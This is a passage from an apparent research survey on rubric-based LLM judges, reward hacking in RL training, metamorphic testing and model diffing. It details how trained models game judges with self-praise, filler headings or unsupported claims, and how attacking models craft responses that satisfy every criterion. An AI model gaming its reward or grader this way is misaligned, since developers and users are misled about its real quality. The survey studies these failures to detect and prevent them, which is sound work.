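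If a pipeline selected the top 30% of proposals, replacing the judge with a new version changed 37% to 59% of the selection, depending on the model. Some of this was chance, because rescoring the proposals with the same version also changed the selection, but switching to the new version changed 12 to 35 percentage points more. The new versions were not consistently stricter, since GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 but a larger DeepSeek model was more lenient than the smaller one it replaced.

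The paper proposes an audit of about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of examples known to be good or flawed. If more than half the scores share a single value, or the judge barely separates good examples from flawed ones, the developer should not use that judge. If the judge separates them but the ranking has changed by more than repeated scoring would explain, the developer should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If only the overall level of the scores has shifted, adjusting them is enough. The thresholds came partly from the same data, although the audit's diagnosis also fitted the GPT and DeepSeek replacements. When training produces the change, it is safest to have the same version of the judge score the model before and after training.

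### Is agreement with people enough?

A developer might object that none of this matters if the judge agrees with people. Human raters also weigh criteria against each other without explaining how, so a judge that makes the same choices seems to be working as intended.

Pan and colleagues distinguish whether a rubric supports a verdict from whether people agree with it. They applied the dominance rule directly to MultiPref raters' own criterion scores, without an LLM, and compared the verdicts with each rater's overall choice. The two conflicted in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%). When they replaced each rater's criterion scores with the average of the other three raters' scores, conflicts rose to 780 (28.8%). Every verdict followed the rule in both cases. Conversely, a judge can match a rater's choice by using a trade-off that the rubric does not contain.

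It also matters which people the judge agrees with, because it can't agree with two raters who choose opposite winners. Among the 23 pairs where four raters agreed on the direction of every criterion, seven still had raters who chose opposite winners. In four of those seven, even raters with identical criterion scores did so.

The objection is strongest when the developer only wants to predict what a particular group of users will prefer, because those users' choices are then the standard. It is much weaker when the rubric expresses a policy, such as how much a model may reveal about explosives. Conflicts between criteria may be rare in the data, but the policy exists to settle them. In HUMAINE, a judge that followed dominance where it applied and chose at random elsewhere would match people in roughly 91% of comparisons, ignoring those where the person chose no overall winner. The developer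 should therefore measure agreement separately for the comparisons that the rubric decides and for those that need an added trade-off. Even then, agreement on ordinary replies may not last once the developer trains a model to score higher on the rubric.

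## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy the rubric?

Training a model to satisfy a rubric can lead to reward hacking, where the model learns to write replies that the judge wrongly scores highly. In the usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several replies to each prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. If the judge wrongly gives full marks to one in 50 of the model's ordinary replies, the error hardly changes a measurement. But those replies score above average, so training makes them more common, and after a few hundred steps the model may write little else.

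### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias is the combined effect of the judge's systematic preferences, such as a preference for long or flattering replies. The noise is random variation between gradings. Reward hacking occurs when average bias rises during training while average true quality stays the same or falls.

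Suppose one refusal has a true quality of 0.70 and the judge scores it without bias. Another has a true quality of 0.65, but it ends with a phrase describing the reply as respectful, and the judge adds an undeserved 0.10 for that. The average scores are then 0.70 and 0.75, so training favours the worse refusal. Noise may reverse the order in a single grading, but it averages out over many. The bias does not average out, because the judge rewards the same phrase every time and the model can add it to any reply.

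Developers can't observe true quality directly, so Wang and colleagues added a bias of their own. One judge scored each response against the rubric as usual. A second judge looked for a particular feature and added 0.5 to the score if it was there. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the total and tracked the first judge's score separately. They used one dataset on following instructions and another, HealthBench, on medical conversations. The table shows the training step at which they judged that hacking had begun:

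| Rewarded feature | Following instructions | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 | 91 |
| A blessing for the user | No hacking | 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A fixed format | 301 | No hacking |

Within each dataset, hacking began earlier when the feature was more common in good replies at the start of training. Self-praise was more common in bad replies, so the model took longer to learn that it increased the reward.

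The model rewarded for self-praise in medical conversations scored 36.1 on HealthBench after training, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the added bias. Such damage might not show up on a general benchmark. Rewarding self-praise on the other dataset lowered the model's score for following instructions from 31.7 to 23.7, but barely changed its score on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat (10.3 to 10.5).

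Wang and colleagues also built an agent that compares early and late responses in the training logs to find when hacking began. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which looked at one step at a time, each missed three of the six cases. Each case involved a single artificial bias, whereas ordinary judges have several at once.

Ordinary judges do have some of these biases. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that earned credit under its rubric by claiming its answer was correct. The model's average score fell when the researchers told the judge to ignore such claims and to quote the supporting text for each content criterion.

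A developer may be able to predict which weakness a model will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often a model produced each kind of empty answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where hacking occurred, the kind with the highest product spread first. Their judges compared mathematical answers with a known solution, so the rule may not hold for rubrics.

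### When the judge misapplies a sound criterion

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied judges without an added bias in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same responses with the same rubrics but did not influence training.

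Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The stronger judge prevented most of this problem, but the share still stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

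The 53,447 wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size:

- The criterion required several things, and the judge accepted only some of them (36%).
- The judge credited something that the response implied or left out (35%).
- The judge accepted a related point, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim (29%).

The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors. A developer can reduce the first kind of error by splitting "apologises and offers a lawful alternative" into two criteria.

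In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the damage extends to questions and rubrics the model did not train on. They trained Qwen3 models on medicine or science, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each model's answers on a separate benchmark. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, which is why developers often train with a weaker one.

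In medicine, the training judge's and independent judge's scores for the largest model rose together until about step 240. The independent score then peaked at 31% and began to fall, while the training score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In science, the independent score peaked near step 200 and had dropped by about 22 points by step 600. By then, many responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and late in training every science response reached the length limit.

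The independent judge may be too strict, but constant strictness would lower its scores by the same amount throughout, so it would not explain why they fell while the training judge's scores rose. The independent judge's errors could also have changed as the responses changed. The two curves alone cannot rule this out, but the empty headings suggest that the responses did get worse.

### When the rubric leaves something out

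A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse response. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without one. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

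The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should contain, and only 9% on things it should avoid or get right. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the rubrics.

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports a related problem with criteria that are in the rubric. As a model trained on chat prompts, its rubric score kept rising, but its win rate on Arena-Hard rose and then fell. Its scores on the few criteria about conciseness declined steadily, because adding material to satisfy the many other criteria could raise its total score more than the extra length lowered it.

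*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to adding up the scores for each criterion. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 medical cases and recalculated the scores. Mentioning another relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it.

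Training raised the model's score on rubrics like those used in training from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score on separate criteria written by doctors from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Length was not the main cause of the drop, because a version trained to write answers 42% shorter still scored only 27.1 on the doctors' criteria.

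The researchers then grouped the criteria so that a response earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. They also added conditions that cancel a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them gave a score of 34.9, so most of the gain came from changing how the criteria were combined.

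The effect depended on the subject. With ordinary addition, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in general dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. A developer who trains a model on a rubric for refusals therefore can't assume that the results from medicine will apply.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues propose rubric dropout as a remedy, which removes a random selection of criteria from the rubric at every training step. The remaining criteria are the same for all responses to a given prompt, so their scores stay comparable. If a tidy summary always satisfies "is well organised", the model normally earns credit for it at every step. With half the criteria removed, it earns that credit only about half the time, so replies that are better in several ways have an advantage over replies that rely on one trick.

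The table gives the independent judge's scores for the largest model. The last three rows are averages over steps 400 to 600:

| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, no dropout | 31.2% | 67.5% |
| No dropout | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score still fell 16 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped, compared with 22 without dropout. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the rest no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. Xia and colleagues, at other institutions, tested dropout on a smaller model and found late-training gains of 1.3 to 4.2 points over the ordinary rubric score.

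Many rubrics repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria ask for clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which improved the independent score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, from the model with 4 billion parameters in medicine, is doubtful. The researchers ran each method twice in that setting and reported the later pair of runs, but averaging both pairs reduces the gain to less than 1 point. The other results come from single runs.

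Dropout mainly addresses a judge that gives credit too easily. It cannot penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. For neglected criteria, Xia and colleagues instead compare responses separately on each aspect of quality and weight the aspects equally. On Arena-Hard, this improved the late-training average by 5.1 points, compared with 2.1 for the better dropout setting. In medicine, where the criteria were more evenly spread, the two methods did about equally well. For aspects missing from the rubric, Xia and colleagues add a score from a model trained on people's general preferences, after removing the part that the rubric already accounts for. They tested this addition only on chat.

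### Attacking the rubric before training

Another approach is to look for the missing criteria before the model can exploit their absence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, present RubricArmor, which repeats two steps for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacking model writes a bad response that meets every criterion. A separate judge confirms that the response has a serious fault.
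2. A repairing model revises the rubric so that the response loses marks. A reviewer checks that the revision detects the fault and keeps the other valid criteria.

In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer was Paris. A response that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks, so the repaired rubric also checked the location.

RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better response in 77.1% of pairs where one response was known to be better, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible faults instead of writing an actual bad response.

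Training on RubricArmor's rubrics also gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, across three models and several general benchmarks. This is only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the experiments did not track the training score against an independent one. The method also depends on the judge that confirms the faults. If the judge wrongly confirms a good feature as a fault, the repaired rubric will penalise that feature.

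*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests for one dangerous kind of gap, where a rubric rewards a conclusion that the supplied evidence cannot support. The benchmark has 169 tasks that demand such a conclusion and 48 similar tasks that do have an answer. One task asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the documents report no trials of prevention. A model wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for answering "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. An attacking model gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest reply that the evidence gives no such number scored 36.

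A rubric fails the test if a dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one. Rubrics written by 11 models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, and on 36% to 98% of 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty. Rubrics based on a list of what the evidence does and does not support never failed on those 45 tasks, so the difficulty lay in writing the rubric. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of evidence helped, but their rubrics still failed on 22%, 36% and 49% of the difficult tasks.

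These percentages depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer is dishonest. For one set of 45 rubrics and attacks, the failure rate was 33% with one such model, 67% with another and 76% with a third. So the benchmark is more useful for finding bad rubrics than for estimating how common they are.

When the two scores diverge, the right fix depends on whether the judge is misreading the rubric or the rubric omits the flaw. To find out, the developer should first have a stronger judge regrade some responses with the same rubric. If the stronger judge rejects points that the training judge awarded, the training judge is at fault, and replacing it, requiring quotations or using dropout may help. If the stronger judge confirms the points but people still prefer the old replies, the developer needs to change the criteria or how they are combined.

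### Which score can certify the result?

The score used in training cannot show that training has worked. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' science runs, the average training score was 94.8% without dropout and 95.7% with half the criteria dropped, but the independent judge's scores for the two models differed by 7 points. In medicine, the model without dropout had the higher training score, although it was the worse model.

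A developer who trains a model to refuse more politely should therefore test it with a different judge, new requests and some criteria kept out of training. They should also have people or a judge compare the old and new refusals without seeing the rubric, because only that comparison can reveal a fault that nobody listed. If the developer uses the independent score to decide when to stop training or which run to keep, the score is no longer independent, and they need new requests for the final check.

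Independent judges can also contradict each other. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models compared, without a rubric, science answers from before and after training. One preferred the untrained model's answers in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. When judges disagree this much, the developer has to ask people who know the subject.

Regular independent grading is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They include the rubric in the model's prompt, collect ten responses to each prompt, and measure how much less likely the model is to produce those responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to satisfy the rubric without being given it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, while the training score kept rising almost to the end. However, the panel graded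 with the same rubric, so the gap can indicate when to stop training but not whether the rubric has the right criteria.

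## What must stay the same, and how are unlisted changes found?

A rubric grades one reply at a time, so its score cannot show whether a model gives a sad user and a cheerful user the same facts. A behavioural invariant can show this because it compares replies to related prompts. Developers can write an invariant for anything they know the training should not change. To find changes they did not think of, they need a search that compares replies from the old and new models and proposes differences between them.

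### Testing without an answer key

Behavioural invariants come from metamorphic testing, which three computer scientists, Chen, Cheung and Yiu, proposed in 1998 for programs whose correct outputs are hard to determine. Terragni illustrates it with squaring. A tester who doesn't know the square of 7,919 can still check that the program gives the same result for −7,919. In general, a metamorphic relation has this form:

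if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are related in a certain way, then *f*(*x*₁) and *f*(*x*₂) must be related in a certain way

Here *f* is the program or model, *x*₁ is the source input, and *x*₂ is a follow-up input made by altering it. At least one output is wrong if the outputs break the relation, but both could still be wrong if they satisfy it. For example, a faulty squaring program that only removed the minus sign would pass the test above. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe a relation as a necessary condition for correctness.

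*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced invariance and directional tests for language models as part of a method called CheckList. An invariance test makes a change to the input that should not affect the output. For example, replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline should not change how positive a model rates the tweet, but it changed 20.8% of the ratings from Google's commercial model. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive, but Google's model rated 34.6% of such tweets as clearly more positive. A team at Microsoft spent five hours applying CheckList to a model it had already tested extensively, and found many new faults.

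The same two kinds of test work for forgetting, refusal style and persona:

| Trained change | Invariance relation | Directional relation |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting the withdrawn novel | Rewording a question about the ending does not change whether the model reveals it | Asking about a novel still in the training data makes the model give the ending |
| Politer refusals | Adding spelling mistakes to a harmful request does not change whether the model refuses | Changing "blow up a house" to "blow up a balloon" turns the refusal into an answer |
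| Encouraging persona | Mentioning a bad day does not change the facts in an answer | Changing a failed driving test to a death in the family makes the reply no more cheerful |

Developers still have to choose these relations, and they can choose wrongly. For example, if a developer wants a user who mentions a bad day to get a shorter answer with fewer facts, the persona invariant in the table would penalise the intended behaviour.

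### The LLMorph experiments

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni ran the largest study of this approach. They searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks, and built LLMorph, a program that applies 36 of them. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, covering four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things.

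A companion paper, *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), gives an example. GPT-4o was given a passage stating that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and was asked which geological features glaciers form. It correctly answered "unknown", because the passage doesn't contain that information. When LLMorph added random spaces to the input, GPT-4o answered "cirque". The program could flag the pair without being given the correct answer.

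On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation. GPT-4 had the lowest rate at 14% and Hermes 2 the highest at 21%. Violation rates varied much more between relations, from almost zero to 80%. The relation with the 80% rate swaps two things that have a one-way relationship, such as a parent and a child, and requires the model to name the opposite relationship. Some of these violations may not be real faults, because a pair can have several correct relationships.

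Ordinary randomness also accounts for part of the 18%. One of the 36 relations leaves the input unchanged and requires the same output both times. It failed in 10% of tests, compared with 17% for paraphrasing, although the mix of tasks differed somewhat. When the researchers ran each failing test ten times in total, only 28% failed every time. Developers should therefore measure how often a model contradicts itself on identical prompts before attributing a failure to paraphrasing. For open-ended replies, it makes more sense to compare rates over many samples, such as how often the model reveals the novel's ending under each wording.

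Cho and colleagues also checked the models' answers against the datasets' labels. The results are clearest for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, because it has only three possible answers. In 23% of those tests, the answer to the source input was wrong but the relation still held. In another 6%, the answer was wrong and the relation failed, so the relations flagged only about one in five wrong answers. This is probably because a model that misreads a sentence often misreads the altered version in the same way. But the relations also failed in 13% of tests where the source answer was right, and these failures can reveal faults that an answer key for the original questions would miss.

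### When the comparison decides the result

The researchers read more than 900 violations and judged 62% of them to be real faults. The most common cause of false positives was a badly altered input. In a question about Chile, for example, LLMorph misspelled "capital" as "apitpul", which a person might not recognise either. Another example is replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review, which can reasonably raise the rating. In other false positives, both outputs were acceptable, such as "son" and "successor" for the relationship between Charles I and Charles II. False positives made up between 0% and 70% of violations, depending on the relation and the task.

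To compare free text, LLMorph uses a small language model to turn each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how similar the two lists are. The score must be above 0.8 if a relation requires the same meaning, and below 0.4 if it requires a different meaning. Cho and colleagues checked trial results by hand and chose thresholds that kept 75% of the real faults. Terragni acknowledges that the score effectively becomes part of the oracle. Raising the 0.8 threshold to 0.9 would make more pairs fail even if the model being tested had not changed. The score can also be wrong in simple cases. In question answering, 31% of the false positives occurred because LLMorph did not count "unknown" and a similar reply as equivalent.

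The problem would be worse for the warm assistant's advice on antibiotics. "Antibiotics will cure your cold" and "Antibiotics won't cure your cold" share most of their words, so a similarity score might treat them as equivalent. It might also treat a plain "no" and a sympathetic paragraph that says no as different. It would be better to ask an LLM judge one narrow question about each reply, such as whether it says that antibiotics cure colds, and compare the judge's two answers. The judge becomes part of the standard, so the developer has to check its answers against people's judgments, as with any rubric.

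### Why a constant reply passes

A model that gives the same reply to every prompt passes every invariance test. An image classifier that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust to altered pictures, so testers have to measure its accuracy too. A language model that answered "No idea" to everything would not reveal the novel's ending, however the question was worded.

A directional test catches a constant reply only if it requires the output to change. CheckList's "You are lame" test only requires that the rating not become more positive, so a constant rating passes. The relation about a death in the family has the same weakness. Asking about a different novel does catch a constant reply, because the model then has to give a real ending.

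*Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026) studies a related problem in models that read figures. Checking only that a model gives the same answer again misses any error it repeats. The paper instead recommends altering the data in a way that determines how the answer should change. If every value in a bar chart doubles, for example, the total should double. A model that answers 50 both times must be wrong at least once, which we can tell without knowing the true total. But if the true totals were 60 and 120, a model that answered 50 and then 100 would still pass.

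The original model can pass many invariance tests too, because it hasn't been changed, so the developer also needs to test whether the intended change occurred. For the encouraging persona, the developer could collect old and new replies to 200 setbacks and ask a judge which reply in each pair is more encouraging, without revealing which model wrote it. If the new model wins only about 100 of the 200 comparisons, the training has probably had no effect. This comparison cannot detect mode collapse, so the developer should also measure how much the replies vary. CheckList's third kind of test, the minimum functionality test, can also show whether the intended change occurred, using simple prompts for which the tester knows what the output should be like.

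### Keeping the tests for the next update

Developers can keep these tests as a regression set, which they rerun whenever the model changes. Terragni suggests starting with five to ten relations and watching how the failure rate changes over time. False positives matter less when comparing versions, because a test that wrongly fails for both does not affect the difference between their failure rates.

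Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing every update on a fixed regression set and on fresh prompts that differ from the usual ones. They also propose a simple measure of drift:

drift = share of prompts for which the old and new versions produce different outcomes

An outcome is a broad category, such as answering, declining to answer or passing the request to a person. If the outcome changes on 30 of 1,000 prompts, drift is 3%, and somebody should inspect those 30 cases. Some of the changes may be improvements. As Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, the measure misses a change in content if the category stays the same. A warm assistant that began to endorse antibiotics for colds would have zero drift on a prompt about them, because the old and new versions both answer.

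An overall score can hide a serious failure in one area. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) therefore groups test prompts by the risk they represent and sets a separate pass mark for each group. Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand with 25 programming prompts on several Claude models. Code for databases and authentication remained stable across versions, but tasks that required a strict data format often produced different results. One database function passed every test on one day and failed a test the next, although the model's name had not changed. The researchers wrote the prompts by anticipating likely failures, and they acknowledge that such a set has no guaranteed coverage of the important behaviour.

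### Generating and testing hypotheses

A regression set can find only the kinds of change that somebody thought to test. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automate the search for other changes:

1. They sort a large bank of prompts into groups by subject and collect responses from the original and changed models.
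2. For each group, a strong language model reads about 20 responses from each model and describes how they differ. This description is the hypothesis.
3. A second language model reads the hypothesis and one response to a fresh prompt, without knowing which model wrote it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the response matches the description of the original model.
4. After 80 to 400 such ratings, a two-sample test checks whether the two models' responses received different ratings.
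5. The strong model summarises the hypotheses that passed into a few themes.

Fresh prompts are necessary because any two sets of 20 responses differ somehow, and a language model can nearly always describe the difference. The number of hypotheses creates another problem. If a developer tested 135 worthless hypotheses at the usual 5% level, about seven would pass by chance. Pope and colleagues control this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit:

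limit for the *i*-th smallest p-value = (*i* / number of hypotheses) × 0.05

The procedure finds the last p-value in the ranking that is within its limit, then accepts its hypothesis and all those ranked before it. With 135 hypotheses, the limit is about 0.0004 for the smallest p-value and 0.015 for the 41st. The procedure is meant to keep false discoveries to an average of no more than 5% of the accepted hypotheses.

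The researchers first checked whether the method could find differences they had created. They instructed a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas, then searched for that persona using prompts about the other 35. All four runs for each persona produced at least one accepted hypothesis that described it. However, an instructed persona can be easy to detect. When the second language model rated one response from each model, it put them in the right order 94% of the time. For the real trained changes they tested next, the average was between 58% and 74%.

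One of those changes was a set of ten factual edits to a Llama model, which were supposed to affect only the edited facts. At least one edit was about Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterwards, the model often brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union when the prompt was about something else, and it described entertainers as political figures. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A benchmark based on yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change.

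The results for a Llama 2 model trained to forget Harry Potter depended on the prompts. None of the 135 hypotheses from prompts about values and personality passed. On average, fewer than one of the 15 hypotheses from questions about common misconceptions passed, but about 10 of 50 passed when the models completed sentences from Wikipedia. The changed model left more sentences unfinished and more often gave people the wrong roles. The effect was mild, but a developer using only the personality prompts would have missed it.

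An accepted hypothesis helps to tell the two models apart, but it may combine several differences, and some of its details may be wrong. The summarised themes have no statistical test of their own. A developer who reads that a model now mistakes entertainers for politicians should therefore count how often each model makes this mistake, and add that test to the regression set.

The intended change can also hide side effects. For a warmer assistant, the hypothesis "the new model is more sympathetic" would fit nearly every reply, so the search might miss that the model endorses false claims. Pope and colleagues' method has an option that lists the themes already found and prompts for different ones. The developer could also compare the warm model with a copy of the original that has been instructed to be warm. Both would sound sympathetic, so other differences should be easier to find.

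### Do model internals help?

Researchers call the search for systematic differences between two models "model diffing". *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods. In the simpler one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses, then similar differences are grouped and each group is summarised. The other method feeds the responses to a separate reader model and uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down the reader model's internal activity into many features that people can interpret. Features that occur more often with one model's responses become hypotheses about how the two models differ. Neither method needs access to the internals of the models being compared, so both work on models that a company offers only as a service.

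Both methods searched responses to 1,000 real chatbot prompts, and an LLM judge checked their hypotheses on 500 others. They were about equally good at predicting which model would show a behaviour, but the plain method described behaviour more generally. When the researchers compared two versions of Gemini, the plain method reported that the newer one used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. The researchers confirmed that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

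Another test compared a Qwen model with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected that the fine-tuned version gave harmful advice, but only the plain method detected that its responses were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. A developer looking for bad advice could easily have left response length off the list, although most users would notice the difference.

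Neither method revealed that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman, though they did find side effects, such as less detailed answers. The model never stated its assumption in response to these prompts, so comparing the text could not have exposed it.

A developer who has the parameters of both the original and changed models can compare their internal activity directly. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, MNEME, that runs both models on the same general text. It then trains a crosscoder, a network that describes the activity of both models with a shared set of about 100,000 features, and measures which features became stronger or weaker after the change. A language model describes each of these features from the texts that activate it most, and MNEME sorts the descriptions by subject.

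Kassem and colleagues used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from three models, then tested whether MNEME could predict which MMLU subjects the models had become worse at. Its accuracy was between 92% and 98% in the detailed results, although the abstract gives a maximum of 95%. Random guessing scored 47%. This is a useful check of the method, but a developer who wants to know about those subjects can run MMLU itself. MNEME would be more valuable for side effects that no benchmark covers, but the evidence for those is weaker. For a model trained to write insecure code, it identified 68% of the features or cases linked to harmful behaviour. Judging by the published scores, this test seems to have contained only real cases, so the scores don't show how often MNEME would raise a false alarm.

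In one experiment, a much simpler approach did as well as MNEME. Ordinary instruction training had made a Llama 2 model less safe, and MNEME scored 92.9% at detecting this. GPT-4o scored 94.1% by guessing the likely side effects from the kind of training, without examining the model's internals. It therefore makes sense to ask a capable model for likely side effects and test those before training a crosscoder.

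### What a search can miss

Rare behaviour is hard to find by reading samples. In the Qwen test, the hypothesis about harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of prompts. At that rate, a random sample of 20 responses would contain no such advice about half the time, so the language model that writes the hypotheses would have no examples of it to work from. Sorting the prompts by subject helps if the behaviour is concentrated in one group, but not if it is spread thinly across all of them.

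A search's settings can also hide some changes. To reduce costs, Pope and colleagues cut most responses off at 112 tokens, so they could not have seen a typical response shrink from 500 tokens to 200, and they might miss changes to the alternatives that many refusals offer at the end. They also told the language model to focus more on content than style. That suits a search for forgetting, but a developer who has changed a model's refusal style should probably give the opposite instruction. Both text-based methods compare single replies, so they would miss a model that refuses at first but complies when the user asks again.

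MNEME can examine features that never appear in a reply, but only if the general text activates them. Kassem and colleagues warn that this text may not cover narrow subjects well. A change in a feature is also only correlational evidence, so the developer would need a controlled experiment to show that the training caused a particular side effect.

If a search finds nothing, the developer needs to know what it could have found. Kempf and colleagues' measures cover only the hypotheses that a method produces, so they can't be used to count the differences it missed. The developer could instead plant a known difference by replacing 3% of the new model's replies with versions that endorse a false claim, then run the search again. If the report still doesn't mention false claims, the search would probably have missed a real side effect of the same size.

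## How can a change of persona be shown to have worked?

A change of persona is the hardest of the three changes to specify. Forgetting concerns one subject and refusal style concerns one kind of request, but an encouraging persona should show in almost every reply. Few prompts are left on which the model should behave exactly as before. Instead, the facts and the quality of the advice have to stay the same within each reply.

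A persona has no fixed wording either, and how strongly it shows should depend on the situation. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) note that a warm assistant should answer a grieving user differently from someone planning a trip. They also separate style, which is how an assistant sounds, from stance, which is what it recommends, disputes or refuses. In an informal test, they ran a sceptical character and an earnest one on the same model and asked both about a coworker who takes credit for the user's work. The characters sounded quite different, but both recommended a calm conversation and suggested almost the same words for it. Only the sceptical one advised the user to document the evidence. A change of style alone might satisfy a developer who wants an encouraging tone, but a more candid model needs a change of stance, which a judge that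 grades tone cannot detect.

### Writing down a character and training it

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open method for training a model's character. They applied it to three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 11 personas that included humorous, poetic, loving and deliberately misaligned ones. The method has three stages:

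1. The researchers write a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A larger model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character, while the small model answers the same prompts without it. Preference training then makes the in-character answers more likely and the small model's own answers less likely.
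3. The small model writes about its own character and holds conversations with itself, which produces 12,000 texts. It then trains on these texts.

The last stage is meant to teach details that the constitution leaves out. In one text from this stage, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

### Measuring which traits a model prefers

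Maiya and colleagues don't use personality questionnaires to check the result, because earlier studies found only a weak correlation between a model's description of itself and people's impressions of it. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) also cites evidence that a model may report a changed trait without reliably behaving differently. Self-reports would be especially doubtful here because the third stage trains the model on descriptions of its own character, which it could learn to recite while otherwise behaving as before.

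Maiya and colleagues measure the model's revealed preferences, which they infer from its choices. They pick two traits at random from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and instruct the model to adopt the one it prefers without naming it. The model then answers an ordinary user prompt, and an LLM judge decides which of the two traits the answer shows.

The researchers collected 25,000 such judgments and treated each one as a match between two traits. From the results they calculated Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. In the usual formula, the difference between two scores predicts how often one trait will beat the other:

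P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

Two traits with equal scores each win half the time, and a trait 200 points ahead wins about 76% of the time. Beating a trait with a high score raises the winner's score more than beating one with a low score.

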